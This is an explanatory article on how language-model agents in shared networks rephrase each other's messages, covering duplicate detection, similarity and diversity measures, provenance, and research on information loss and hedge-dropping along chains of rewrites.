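# Redundancy and echo effects when language-model agents repeatedly rephrase the same signal in a shared network

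## What happens when agents read and rewrite each other's messages?

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An agent is a language model that runs repeatedly, reading inputs and acting or posting without a person writing each message. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool can be a search engine, a database query or a function that publishes a post.

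Agents often work in groups, which can be large. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of its current models, the model can coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents and sometimes more than a thousand. In such a group, much of what an agent reads comes from other agents, and much of what it writes may be a rewording of that text. Messages multiply faster than information does, because a reworded report contains at most the original's information plus whatever the writer added, which may be a guess.

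### What an agent sees

Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that calls to a language model are independent of one another, so the software around the model has to supply everything relevant each time, including instructions, the history so far, the results of earlier actions and messages from other agents. This material is called the context, and the context window is the limit on its size. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest Claude windows hold a million tokens.

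When an agent rewrites a post, it passes on only its own text. Unless that text names its source or comes with a record of it, the next reader cannot tell whether the agent checked a server or only read another post.

Agents pass text to one another in several ways, the loosest of which is a feed. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) describes the feed on Moltbook, a social platform where every member is an agent and comments appear below each post in chronological order. A group chat is a tighter arrangement. *GroupChat*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes a single thread shared by all the agents, with a manager agent that picks the next speaker and broadcasts each message to the rest. Microsoft (2024) compares this to people using Teams or WhatsApp.

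Agents can also share a common memory that each of them reads and writes. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which agents communicate only through a public "blackboard". Shared memory is appealing partly because it reduces duplication. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, traces redundancy and high communication overhead to earlier systems in which each agent kept its own memory and sent messages to the others. But the survey also lists clutter among the problems of shared memory.

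In the last arrangement, multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 papers, reports that developers usually paste the earlier arguments into each agent's next input. About 86% of the designs reviewed pass messages on word for word, which keeps the detail but adds redundancy and uses more tokens. About 11% summarise the messages first, which saves tokens but risks dropping something important.

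Debate designs differ in when agents see each other's replies. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, distinguish a sequential design, where each agent sees all the earlier replies, from collective refinement, where every agent answers alone before seeing the others' answers. With three agents, collective refinement starts with three answers uninfluenced by another agent's text, while the sequential design starts with only one. An error in that first answer can reach every other agent.

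A signal is a piece of information that enters the network from outside, such as an observation, a result or a document. A remix is a message that an agent writes by rewording, summarising or extending another agent's message. A remix chain is a sequence of remixes in which each one builds on the previous one.

### Five versions of one report

In an invented example, a monitoring agent watches an online shop's checkout. At 14:20 it posts the signal to a shared feed: "Checkout errors rose from 1% to 4% of orders after the 14:00 software release." Five other agents read the post, and each publishes its own version.

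Agent A posts an exact copy. It loses nothing and adds nothing, and a program that compares characters would find it at once.

Agent B writes, "Since the 2 p.m. deployment, four checkouts in every hundred have failed, up from one." B's post is a near-duplicate, a message that makes the same claims as an earlier one in different words. Because it shares so few words with the original, detecting it requires some measure of similarity in meaning.

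Agent C summarises: "Checkout errors up from 1% to 4% after a release." This is accurate, but it drops the time, which an engineer needs to work out which release to reverse if the shop puts out several a day.

Agent D writes, "The 14:00 release broke the database connection, and checkout errors rose from 1% to 4%." D has seen only the monitoring agent's post, which listed the release first and the errors afterwards, without mentioning a database. D's guess may be right, but readers can't tell that it is a guess because D states it as fact in the same sentence as a measured number.

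Agent E opens the payment log before posting: "Checkout errors rose from 1% to 4% after the 14:00 release. The payment log since then has 190 failed orders, and 171 of them timed out waiting for the card processor." The first sentence is a remix and the second is a new signal. E's decision to check the log depended on the monitoring agent's post, but what E read there was independent, because the log would have contained the same lines if nobody had posted anything. The timeouts also fit poorly with D's explanation about the database.

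Broken into claims, the six messages look like this:

| Claim | Monitoring agent | A | B | C | D | E | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rose from 1% to 4% | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | error monitor |
| The rise followed a release | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | error monitor and release record |
| The release was at 14:00 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | release record |
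| The release broke the database connection | no | no | no | no | yes | no | none |
| Most failures were card-processor timeouts | no | no | no | no | no | yes | payment log |

The feed now holds 19 statements of 5 distinct claims, and 4 of those claims have something outside the network behind them.

### Redundancy, echo, drift and narrowing

Whether a message is redundant depends on what the agent reading it already has in its context window. An agent that has read the monitoring agent's post learns nothing new from the posts by A, B and C, but an agent that joins at 14:40 and sees only B's post learns three things from it. A count of duplicates across the whole feed therefore can't show whether a post is redundant for a particular agent.

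An echo is a remix that readers treat as separate support for a claim although it comes from the same source. Suppose a coordinating agent reads the feed at 14:45 and reports that six agents have confirmed the rise to 4%, when all six messages rely on one reading of one error monitor. If that monitor is faulty, all six are wrong. If the coordinator had instead reported one reading and five repetitions, the feed would be just as redundant but would contain no echo. E's post repeats the 4% figure, but its log reading is separate support for the broader claim that checkouts are failing.

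Drift is a change in the claims. C's version leaves something out and D's adds something, and such changes can accumulate in a remix chain. Suppose agent F reads only D's post and writes "A database failure is causing checkout errors", and agent G reads only F's post and writes "Database outage, checkout down." G's post omits the release, turns a rise to 4% into a total failure, and makes D's guess the main claim. D's post contains a claim that nobody had made before, but it is the only claim in the table with no basis. A filter that rewarded only novelty would therefore keep D's post and discard A's accurate copy.

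Diversity is a property of the whole network, so it can fall even when every post is accurate. Before 14:20 the five agents might have been posting about stock levels, a slow search page and a backlog of refunds. Afterwards all of them are posting about the checkout, and none has asked whether a sale started at 14:00 or a security certificate expired. Counting words can hide this loss, because B's rewording added new vocabulary to the feed but no new idea.

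The log reading kept the example from becoming a closed loop, a setting in which agents receive only each other's outputs. If E lost access to the log and the monitoring agent were switched off, the remaining agents could keep posting and might still do useful work with the information they had. One of them could reason, for instance, that reversing the release for a tenth of customers would show whether the release was to blame. But they could not find out the result of that test or discover that the original 4% was a misreading.

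### When repetition helps, and what it costs

Some repetition is useful, most obviously when it carries a message to agents that missed it. In *AgentsNet* (2025), each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds. If six agents are arranged in a line with the monitoring agent at one end, its report of a problem needs five rounds to reach the other end, and all four agents in between must pass it on. With a limit of four rounds, the last agent never receives it.

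Repetition also guards against loss. When a context window is nearly full, the software can summarise the older text and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns in its guide that overly aggressive compaction can remove subtle details whose importance becomes clear only later. The release time is one such detail. A second copy helps if it is stored elsewhere, in a shared memory or in another agent's context, because a single summary can remove both copies from the same window.

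Independent replication is the most valuable kind of repetition, but its wording can make it look like the least valuable. Suppose agent H places 200 test orders, 8 of them fail, and H posts "4% of checkouts are failing." The post adds no new claim to the feed and reads much like B's, but H has its own evidence. If the error monitor were broken, H's figure would probably have differed from B's. The two posts differ in provenance, the record of where a claim came from, and a program that compares only the wording would miss this.

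Agents that reread a shared transcript can read far more tokens than they write. Suppose *n* agents each post a message of *L* tokens in every round and read the full transcript before posting. In round *k*, each agent reads (*k* − 1)*nL* tokens. Over *r* rounds, the agents together read *n*²*L* × *r*(*r* − 1)/2 tokens but write only *nrL*. With 200-token messages and ten rounds, six agents read 324,000 tokens and a hundred agents read 90 million.

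Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the hundred agents' reading would cost $720 and their writing $8. Caching, which lets the provider reuse text it has already processed, would lower the reading cost to about $158, excluding any storage charge. This assumes that each agent's first reading of a message is billed at full price and later readings at the cached rate of $0.20 per million tokens. These quantities are invented, and few real systems have every agent read everything. The amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents, so doubling the agents quadruples the reading, whether or not the new agents have anything to add.

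The programmer Simon Willison quotes June 2025 figures from Anthropic in which single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Repetition is only one reason for the extra usage, much of which probably comes from searching and other tool use.

Caching does not help with the second problem, which is limited attention. Cached text still takes up room in the context window, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect called context rot. The company's engineering guide describes attention as a budget that every new token draws on. If an agent's software fetches the latest 20 posts from a feed, five remixes of the checkout report take the place of five posts about something else.

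The third problem is false confidence. By the time F and G have posted, three messages name the database as the fault, and one, which is backed by a log, names the card processor. A coordinator that goes by the number of messages will send the engineers to the database.

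## How can a rewording be told from a new contribution?

To avoid that mistake, a coordinator has to count contributions instead of messages. Software can compare a new message with earlier ones by characters, words, overall meaning or individual claims. The comparisons that need little compute can run on every post, but they fail on some of the checkout messages.

### Characters and words

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and two different texts almost never share one. A program can therefore store a code for each earlier post and look up each new post in a single step. This catches agent A's exact copy, but if A had dropped the full stop, the code would have been completely different. Developers can strip out punctuation and capital letters before hashing, but the program would still miss B's post, which uses different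 words.

Jaccard similarity measures shared vocabulary. It divides the number of words that two texts have in common by the number of different words in the two together:

*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

The monitoring agent's post contains 14 different words, counting "14:00" and "4%" as words, and C's summary contains 10. They share 8 of the 16 different words used across both, so the score is 8/16, or 0.50. B's post shares only "the" and "from" with the original and scores 2/27, or 0.07. If an agent reversed the news and wrote, "Checkout errors fell from 4% to 1% of orders after the 14:00 software release," its post would score 13/15, or 0.87. This measure would therefore classify the false message as a near-duplicate and B's accurate rewording as a new contribution.

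The same pattern appears in ordinary writing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses text similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. In the test sentences, reversed instructions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. A writer can usually reverse a sentence by adding or swapping a word or two, but has to replace nearly all the words to restate it in fresh ones.

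### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Texts whose embeddings point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score around 0.

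Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses four. The monitoring agent's post is (3, 1, 0, 0), B's post is (3, 0, 1, 0), and a post about the refund backlog is (0, 0, 0, 2). The refund post has a cosine similarity of 0 with each of the others. The monitoring agent's post and B's post have a similarity of 9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9, so B's post now correctly appears to be a near-duplicate.

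A text that contradicts another can also score very high. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that a long sentence about research funding had a similarity of 0.96 to the original after a harmless insertion of "very well", and 0.98 after a negation. In Frias's audit, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. The software Frias examined raised an alarm only below 0.60, so it let through all 56 instructions whose meaning the tests had changed, none of which scored below 0.83. It did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should".

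Embedding models often miss differences in numbers, which is a problem for a feed full of measurements. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models a thousand questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, similarity between numbers followed their written form more closely than their size. A system that compares embeddings could therefore mistake a post reporting that checkout errors had reached 40% for a rewording of one that said 4%.

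Embeddings carry some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score in roughly 79% to 90% of pairings. These figures are imprecise because each task had only ten pairs of each kind. The comparison also held the number of shared words constant, which doesn't happen in normal use.

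A filter also needs a cut-off, a similarity score above which it treats two texts as duplicates. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows that the usable range can be narrow with the embedding model BGE-large. At 0.80, "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" can count as duplicates. At 0.95, the filter misses real duplicates such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". *CREDENCE* uses 0.92, but another embedding model would need its own value. Frias tested five cut-offs from working software on nine model configurations, and balanced accuracy never rose above 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

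### The Vendi Score

Pairwise similarity doesn't directly say how much variety a whole feed contains. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of biodiversity, estimates the number of effectively distinct items in a set. For *n* messages, it starts from a table *K* of the similarities between every pair. It then takes the eigenvalues λ of *K*/*n*, which add up to 1 and describe how the set's content is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

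VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all *n* messages are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If they are all unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*.

The three invented embeddings give this table:

| | Monitoring agent | B | Refund post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Refund post | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two checkout posts contribute eigenvalues of 1 + 0.9 and 1 − 0.9, and the refund post contributes 1. Dividing by three gives 0.633, 0.033 and 0.333. The values of −λ ln λ are then 0.289, 0.113 and 0.366, which add up to 0.769, so the score is e^0.769, or about 2.16. Without B's post the score would be exactly 2, so B adds about 0.16 of an item, whereas an unrelated third post would have added a whole item.

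The score also depends on how often each item appears. If B had posted an exact copy, the eigenvalues would be 0.667, 0.333 and 0, and the score would fall to 1.89. With 99 copies of the checkout report and one refund post, it would be 1.06, although the feed would still contain both pieces of news. The score can therefore fall because agents are copying more, even when no news has disappeared. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers versions with an adjustable order. Low orders give more weight to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. For the three posts in the table, the score is 2.42 at order 0.5 and 1.58 at infinite order.

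A simpler alternative is the average dissimilarity between two randomly drawn texts. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure the variety of people's answers. High values are harder to interpret with this measure. For *m* equally common and unrelated kinds of text, it equals 1 − 1/*m*, so going from 10 kinds to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi Score doubles.

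The Vendi Score is computed from embeddings, so it shares their errors with numbers and negation. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) points out that it counts geometrically distinct embeddings, which may differ from the number of distinct pieces of evidence. Its absolute value also depends on the embedding model. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) got 8.08 with one model and 5.85 with another for the same AI-written research proposals. Rankings vary less between models. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) ranked several idea-generation methods with five embedding models, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from its main model. But in Chen and colleagues' study, two of the five groups of proposals swapped places when the model changed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human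 Simulation* (2026) sensibly compares scores only when they come from the same embedding model.

### When vocabulary grows and meaning doesn't

Lexical diversity is how many different words a body of text uses, and semantic diversity is how widely its meanings are spread. The two can move in opposite directions. B's post expands the feed's vocabulary from 14 words to 27 without adding a claim, while D's post adds a claim with only four new words.

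*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. The sentences in one set describe different situations, including a walk without the dog, while those in the other are near-identical paraphrases. A measure based on overlapping word sequences rates the paraphrases as more diverse, at 0.593 against 0.486. A low-order Vendi Score correctly rates the varied set as more diverse, at 2.689 against 1.916. Word-based measures even gave high diversity scores to sentences with their words shuffled at random.

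Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found a much larger gap in conversations between language models. They measured lexical diversity as the number of different words used so far, and semantic diversity as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the current stretch of conversation and the first one. When they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary became about 36 times larger while its semantic diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Someone counting only different words would have concluded that the conversation had become far richer.

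### Comparing claim by claim

The finest comparison splits each message into claims and checks whether the network already has them. An earlier message entails a claim if anyone who accepts the message must also accept the claim. If *D*(*m*) is the set of claims in message *m*, and *H* is the set of earlier claims, then the contribution of *m* is

new(*m*) = {*c* in *D*(*m*) : no *h* in *H* entails *c*}

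B adds no new claims by this test, and D and E add one each. A claim that errors fell, or that they reached 40%, would count as new because the original doesn't entail it.

Entailment also has a direction. The monitoring agent's post entails C's summary, but the summary does not entail the post, because it leaves out the time. If C's message had come first, the monitoring agent's post would have contributed "14:00". Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so no cut-off can distinguish the two orders.

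In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) built a system of this kind for human discussions. A language model extracts the claims from each turn, and the system searches a memory of earlier claims for the most similar ones. The model then decides whether the old and new claims are equivalent, contradictory or unrelated, or whether one entails the other. The system leaves its memory unchanged if the new claim is equivalent to an old one or entailed by it, merges a more specific claim with the old one, replaces an old claim that the new one contradicts, and adds an unrelated claim as a new entry. But it updates a claim only against earlier claims by the same speaker, to preserve disagreements. Under that rule B's post would count as new, so a filter for agents would have to compare claims across speakers.

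*Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents discussing news stories. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the source story supports each claim, and claims scoring below 0.75 count as extensions. In the checkout table, none of B's three claims is an extension, while D and E each have one extension among four claims, so the share of extensions does not distinguish D's guess from E's log reading.

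Claim-level comparison depends on how the software splits the text into claims. The system in *CIG* deliberately removes hedges, so "maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "The transport cost is too high". If D had written that the release *may* have broken the database, this system would have stored the guess as an assertion, and it would have missed the change if a later agent dropped the "may". Jiang and colleagues instead tell their model to keep uncertainty, negation and quantities.

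Comparing a new claim with each earlier claim separately misses claims that follow from two earlier ones combined. Suppose one agent reports that 4% of a shop's orders have failed since a software release, and another reports that the log shows 190 failures over the same period. If both reports count the same failures, the shop has taken about 4,750 orders since the release. Neither report entails that number alone, so a pairwise check would label it new. The number may be useful to an engineer, but it adds no observation to the two reports.

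### Agreement with human judgement

The proposal study by Chen and colleagues provides the most direct test of the Vendi Score. Five doctoral students in AI each compared 100 pairs of proposal sets and chose the set with more diverse ideas in each pair. The Vendi Score agreed with the students' majority choice in 87% of cases, and average pairwise cosine distance did in 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so both did well, and the gap is small for a sample of this size. However, the students compared whole sets, which is easier than deciding whether a single post is redundant. Embeddings did less well on fiction. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a learned measure of diversity matched human rankings of the methods better than cosine distance did.

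Jiang and colleagues tested their claim-level measure of how much information speakers share and agree on against three sets of human-derived scores. The correlations were 0.64, 0.73 and 0.99, on samples of 10, 33 and 16 respectively. On the smallest set, an older language model's overall scores had a correlation of −0.11 with the human-derived scores. A newer model's overall scores reached 0.62, close to the 0.68 it achieved claim by claim. Splitting text into claims may therefore help less as models improve, but ten cases are too few to be sure.

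For single contributions, the best evidence is from *CIG*, where people rated how far each turn in a debate or community meeting advanced the discussion. The number of changes a turn made to the claim memory correlated at 0.72 with these ratings, but the turn's length did almost as well, at 0.70. People who talk longer usually say more, but an agent can easily produce a long paraphrase, so length would probably be a much worse guide in an agent network. The raters agreed only moderately about which turns were novel, which limits how well any measure can match their ratings.

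### New to the network or informative about the world

All these measures compare text with other text, so at best they show whether a message is new relative to the network. Whether it is informative about the world depends on how the agent came to write it. Let *S* be some state of affairs, such as a real rise in checkout errors, and *H* the messages already in the feed. The strength of the evidence that message *m* adds is the ratio

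*P*(*m* | *S* is true, *H*) / *P*(*m* | *S* is false, *H*)

B read only the monitoring agent's post and would have written the same thing whether the error monitor was working or broken. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and B's post should not change anyone's mind. Agent H's result, 8 failures in 200 test orders, is about 178 times as likely if the true failure rate is 4% as if it is still 1%. Suppose a coordinator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor is wrong and the rate is still 1%. B's post leaves that chance at 10%, while H's message lowers it to about 1 in 1,600, even though H makes no new claim.

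| Message | Jaccard similarity to the first post | New words | New claims | Own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exact copy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | no |
| B, rewording | 0.07 | 13 | 0 | no |
| C, summary | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | no |
| D, guess | 0.56 | 4 | 1 | no |
| E, log reading | 0.43 | 16 | 1 | yes |
| H, test orders | 0.12 | 3 | 0 | yes |

The first three columns of numbers do not predict the last one. D's guess might still help a reader who had not thought of the database, since it draws on what the model learned in training about how releases go wrong. But it is not an observation of this release, and another agent running on the same model could have made the same guess on its own.

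In simulations, researchers can measure information directly because they know what remains uncertain. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) measured it in artificial dialogues. The gain per turn fell when turns were repetitive or irrelevant, then rose again when new information arrived. In a real feed, no one knows exactly what remains uncertain, so a filter has to rely on provenance. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system for reviewing medical papers that merges duplicate claims but keeps the list of papers behind each one, and treats a claim with five papers behind it as stronger than a claim with one. In the checkout feed, the same rule would merge the reports of a rise to 4% into one claim with six supporting posts. It would still count echoes as support unless the record traced the posts back to the original reading.

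## What does a message keep and lose along a chain of rewrites?

Each rewrite makes a post harder to trace to the original reading, partly because the words that identify the source are among the first dropped. Researchers study this with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett introduced the design with human participants in 1932, and it works in much the same way with language models.

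The experimenter gives an agent a source text and an instruction, such as to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. Each later agent gets the same instruction and only the previous agent's output. Every agent starts with an empty context, so only the text carries information from one agent to the next. The experimenter then compares the later versions with the source. A change in one chain could be due to chance, so the experimenter runs many chains and looks for changes that recur.

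### The most a rewrite can preserve

A theorem called the data processing inequality sets a ceiling on what these chains can carry. Let *S* be the state of affairs that a message is about, *M*₀ the original message, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on the successive rewrites. The mutual information *I*(*S*; *M*) is the average amount by which reading *M* reduces uncertainty about *S*, measured in bits. If each agent sees only the previous message and has no other access to *S*, then

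*I*(*S*; *M*₀) ≥ *I*(*S*; *M*₁) ≥ *I*(*S*; *M*₂) ≥ …

A rewrite can't contain more information about the source than the text it was made from. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies this limit to teams of agents. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context, then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the message.

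Small rewriting errors add up quickly. In a hypothetical example, a message reports whether checkout errors rose or fell, each equally likely beforehand, and every rewrite has a 10% chance of reversing the direction. The original carries 1 bit of information about the direction, the first rewrite 0.53 bits, the second 0.32, and the tenth less than 0.01, because by then the message is right only 55% of the time.

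A rewrite can also keep everything that matters. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when teams of agents help. In that model, an agent that starts from a summary instead of the full record is at no disadvantage if the summary is "sufficient", meaning that it keeps everything relevant to the task. Agent C's summary of the checkout report, which left out the release time, is sufficient for a manager who asks whether errors rose, but not for the engineer who has to reverse a release.

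The inequality holds only while the previous message is the agent's only link to the source. Training can provide another link: a model that has learned that this shop always releases at 14:00 can restore the time that C left out, and a model that knows a city's name can correct a garbled spelling of it. Tools are usually more dependable than training, as when agent E opened the payment log. An agent can also combine reports from two different monitors into a message that is more informative than either report, though not more than the two together.

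The theorem also counts all the information in a text, including what a reader cannot use. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument for a single agent with the full context assumes that the agent and the team have the same reasoning budget, and that the agent's reasoning does not degrade over a long context. When it does degrade, a team may do better, and a short summary may help a reader more than the longer text it came from.

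### Drift towards a default

The inequality doesn't predict which details will be lost first, so researchers have to run the chains to find out. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 rewrites each, using 20 source texts and six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the chain, the models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

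They were looking for attractors, which are values that chains approach wherever they start. To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = *a* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to an attractor, the value *a*/(1 − *s*), and the strength of the pull towards it is 1 − *s*. For example, if *a* is 80 words and *s* is 0.2 for length, the attractor is 100 words. A 300-word text would shrink to 140 words after 50 rewrites and to 108 after 50 more.

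Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and chains soon settled near zero toxicity. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, so they were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The first rewrite also did not reliably predict later ones. On one task, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic nine steps later.

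These four measures describe a text's style, and they could all stay constant along a chain even if every fact became wrong. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested factual accuracy in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had models translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. A judge model then checked each version against the original, claim by claim.

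One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After Llama 3.1 8B had translated the article into Thai and back ten times, its version had a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth round, the bus received $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. On news articles, accuracy fell four to six times as steeply through Thai as through French, depending on the model. In the hardest setting, which mixed two models and four intermediate languages, about 5% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds.

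This kind of drift also occurs without translation. When the researchers asked models to rephrase 30 news articles in English while preserving the full meaning, accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 rewrites. Chains that mixed three models lost the most accuracy. All the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current models would probably lose accuracy more slowly. The score also measures only the accuracy of what remains, so a version that dropped half the facts and kept the rest intact would get full marks.

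### Paraphrases that go round in circles

A message that is rewritten repeatedly can end up cycling between the same few wordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase their own output 15 times. The chains soon began to alternate between two forms, though the researchers had expected the versions to spread out over the many possible phrasings. In one chain about the US Senate, the seventh version described the filibuster as a "safeguard", the eighth as a "protection", and the ninth as a "safeguard" again, in a sentence almost identical to the seventh.

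To measure this, the researchers compared each version with the one two steps earlier:

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

Here *d* is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.81 for GPT-4o.

The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models. Raising the temperature made the text more varied but eventually turned it into nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round only lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When the researchers also told the model to differ from the previous two versions, it settled into a cycle of three versions.

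According to Wang and colleagues, the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that the earlier text is always a valid paraphrase of the later one. They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished a text, clarified it or translated it back and forth. A filter that compares each post only with the one before it would miss these cycles, because the wording changes substantially at every step. Comparing each post with the one two steps back would show that little had changed.

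### What survives a hundred handovers

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, looked at omissions as well as changes. Each agent ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash and received the previous agent's message with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent," but no order to rephrase it. The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition, then asked a final agent to present the result to a human reader. Five sets of chains tested different kinds of content.

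| Content | Measure | Original | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | details present, of 26 | 26 | 8.8 |
| News article | length in words | 195 | about 50 |
| Ten texts on sweeteners | spread in assertiveness, on a 10-point scale | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Debate on data privacy | viewpoints present, of 3 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| Debate on data privacy | share acknowledging trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
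| Most emotional post | intensity, on a 7-point scale | 6.75 | 3.65 |

The news article reported a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The place name survived in every chain, and the name of the city council survived in half. The cost and other quantities also lasted well. Ghafouri and Ferrara call such details narrative anchors. Percentages, quotations, claims and hedges had half-lives of one to three steps. A councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could therefore lose its "likely", its speaker or both within a few steps. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, so a feed can lose these details in far fewer than 100 rewrites.

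The last agent, which wrote for a human reader, recovered almost none of the lost details, with the average number rising from 8.7 to 8.8. The data processing inequality predicts this, because the agent could learn about the invented article and vote only from the message it received.

Weaker arguments lost more of their content than strong ones when they shared a message. In debates about zoning and about a controversial campus speaker, the researchers combined two strong arguments, which people find persuasive and raise readily, with two valid but weaker ones. After 100 steps, the text kept 25% of the strong arguments' content and 14% of the weaker ones'. When an argument was passed on alone, its strength made little difference. The environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its content alone and 14% when combined with other arguments. An agent with a minor but important caveat might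 therefore do better to post it separately.

Emotional intensity faded unevenly. Very intense posts about a job change lost about three points out of seven, while moderate ones lost less than one. Anger and anxiety mostly remained recognisable along the chain, but when the agents were then asked to write for a human reader, they turned much of the anxiety into hope, and the share of texts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%.

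For each kind of content, about 200 people read either the original or the final version. Those who read the original news article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, and those who read the final version answered 42%. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who objected, though the group did notice that the article gave them too little information. Readers of the sweetener texts, by contrast, found the final versions more credible and trustworthy than the originals, whether the original was hedged or emphatic.

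Some of these losses result from the instruction to pick out the important parts of an article. An agent that drops the number of new jobs is following that instruction. The study also used only one model and one instruction, so the survival rates may not carry over to other systems.

### How "may" becomes "is"

Models drop hedges even when the task gives them no reason to drop anything. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for another audience. One radiologist had written that an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to a chronic lung disease, among other possible causes, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed it to the disease without any hedge.

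Expressed certainty changed in 12% to 75% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did. But the raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

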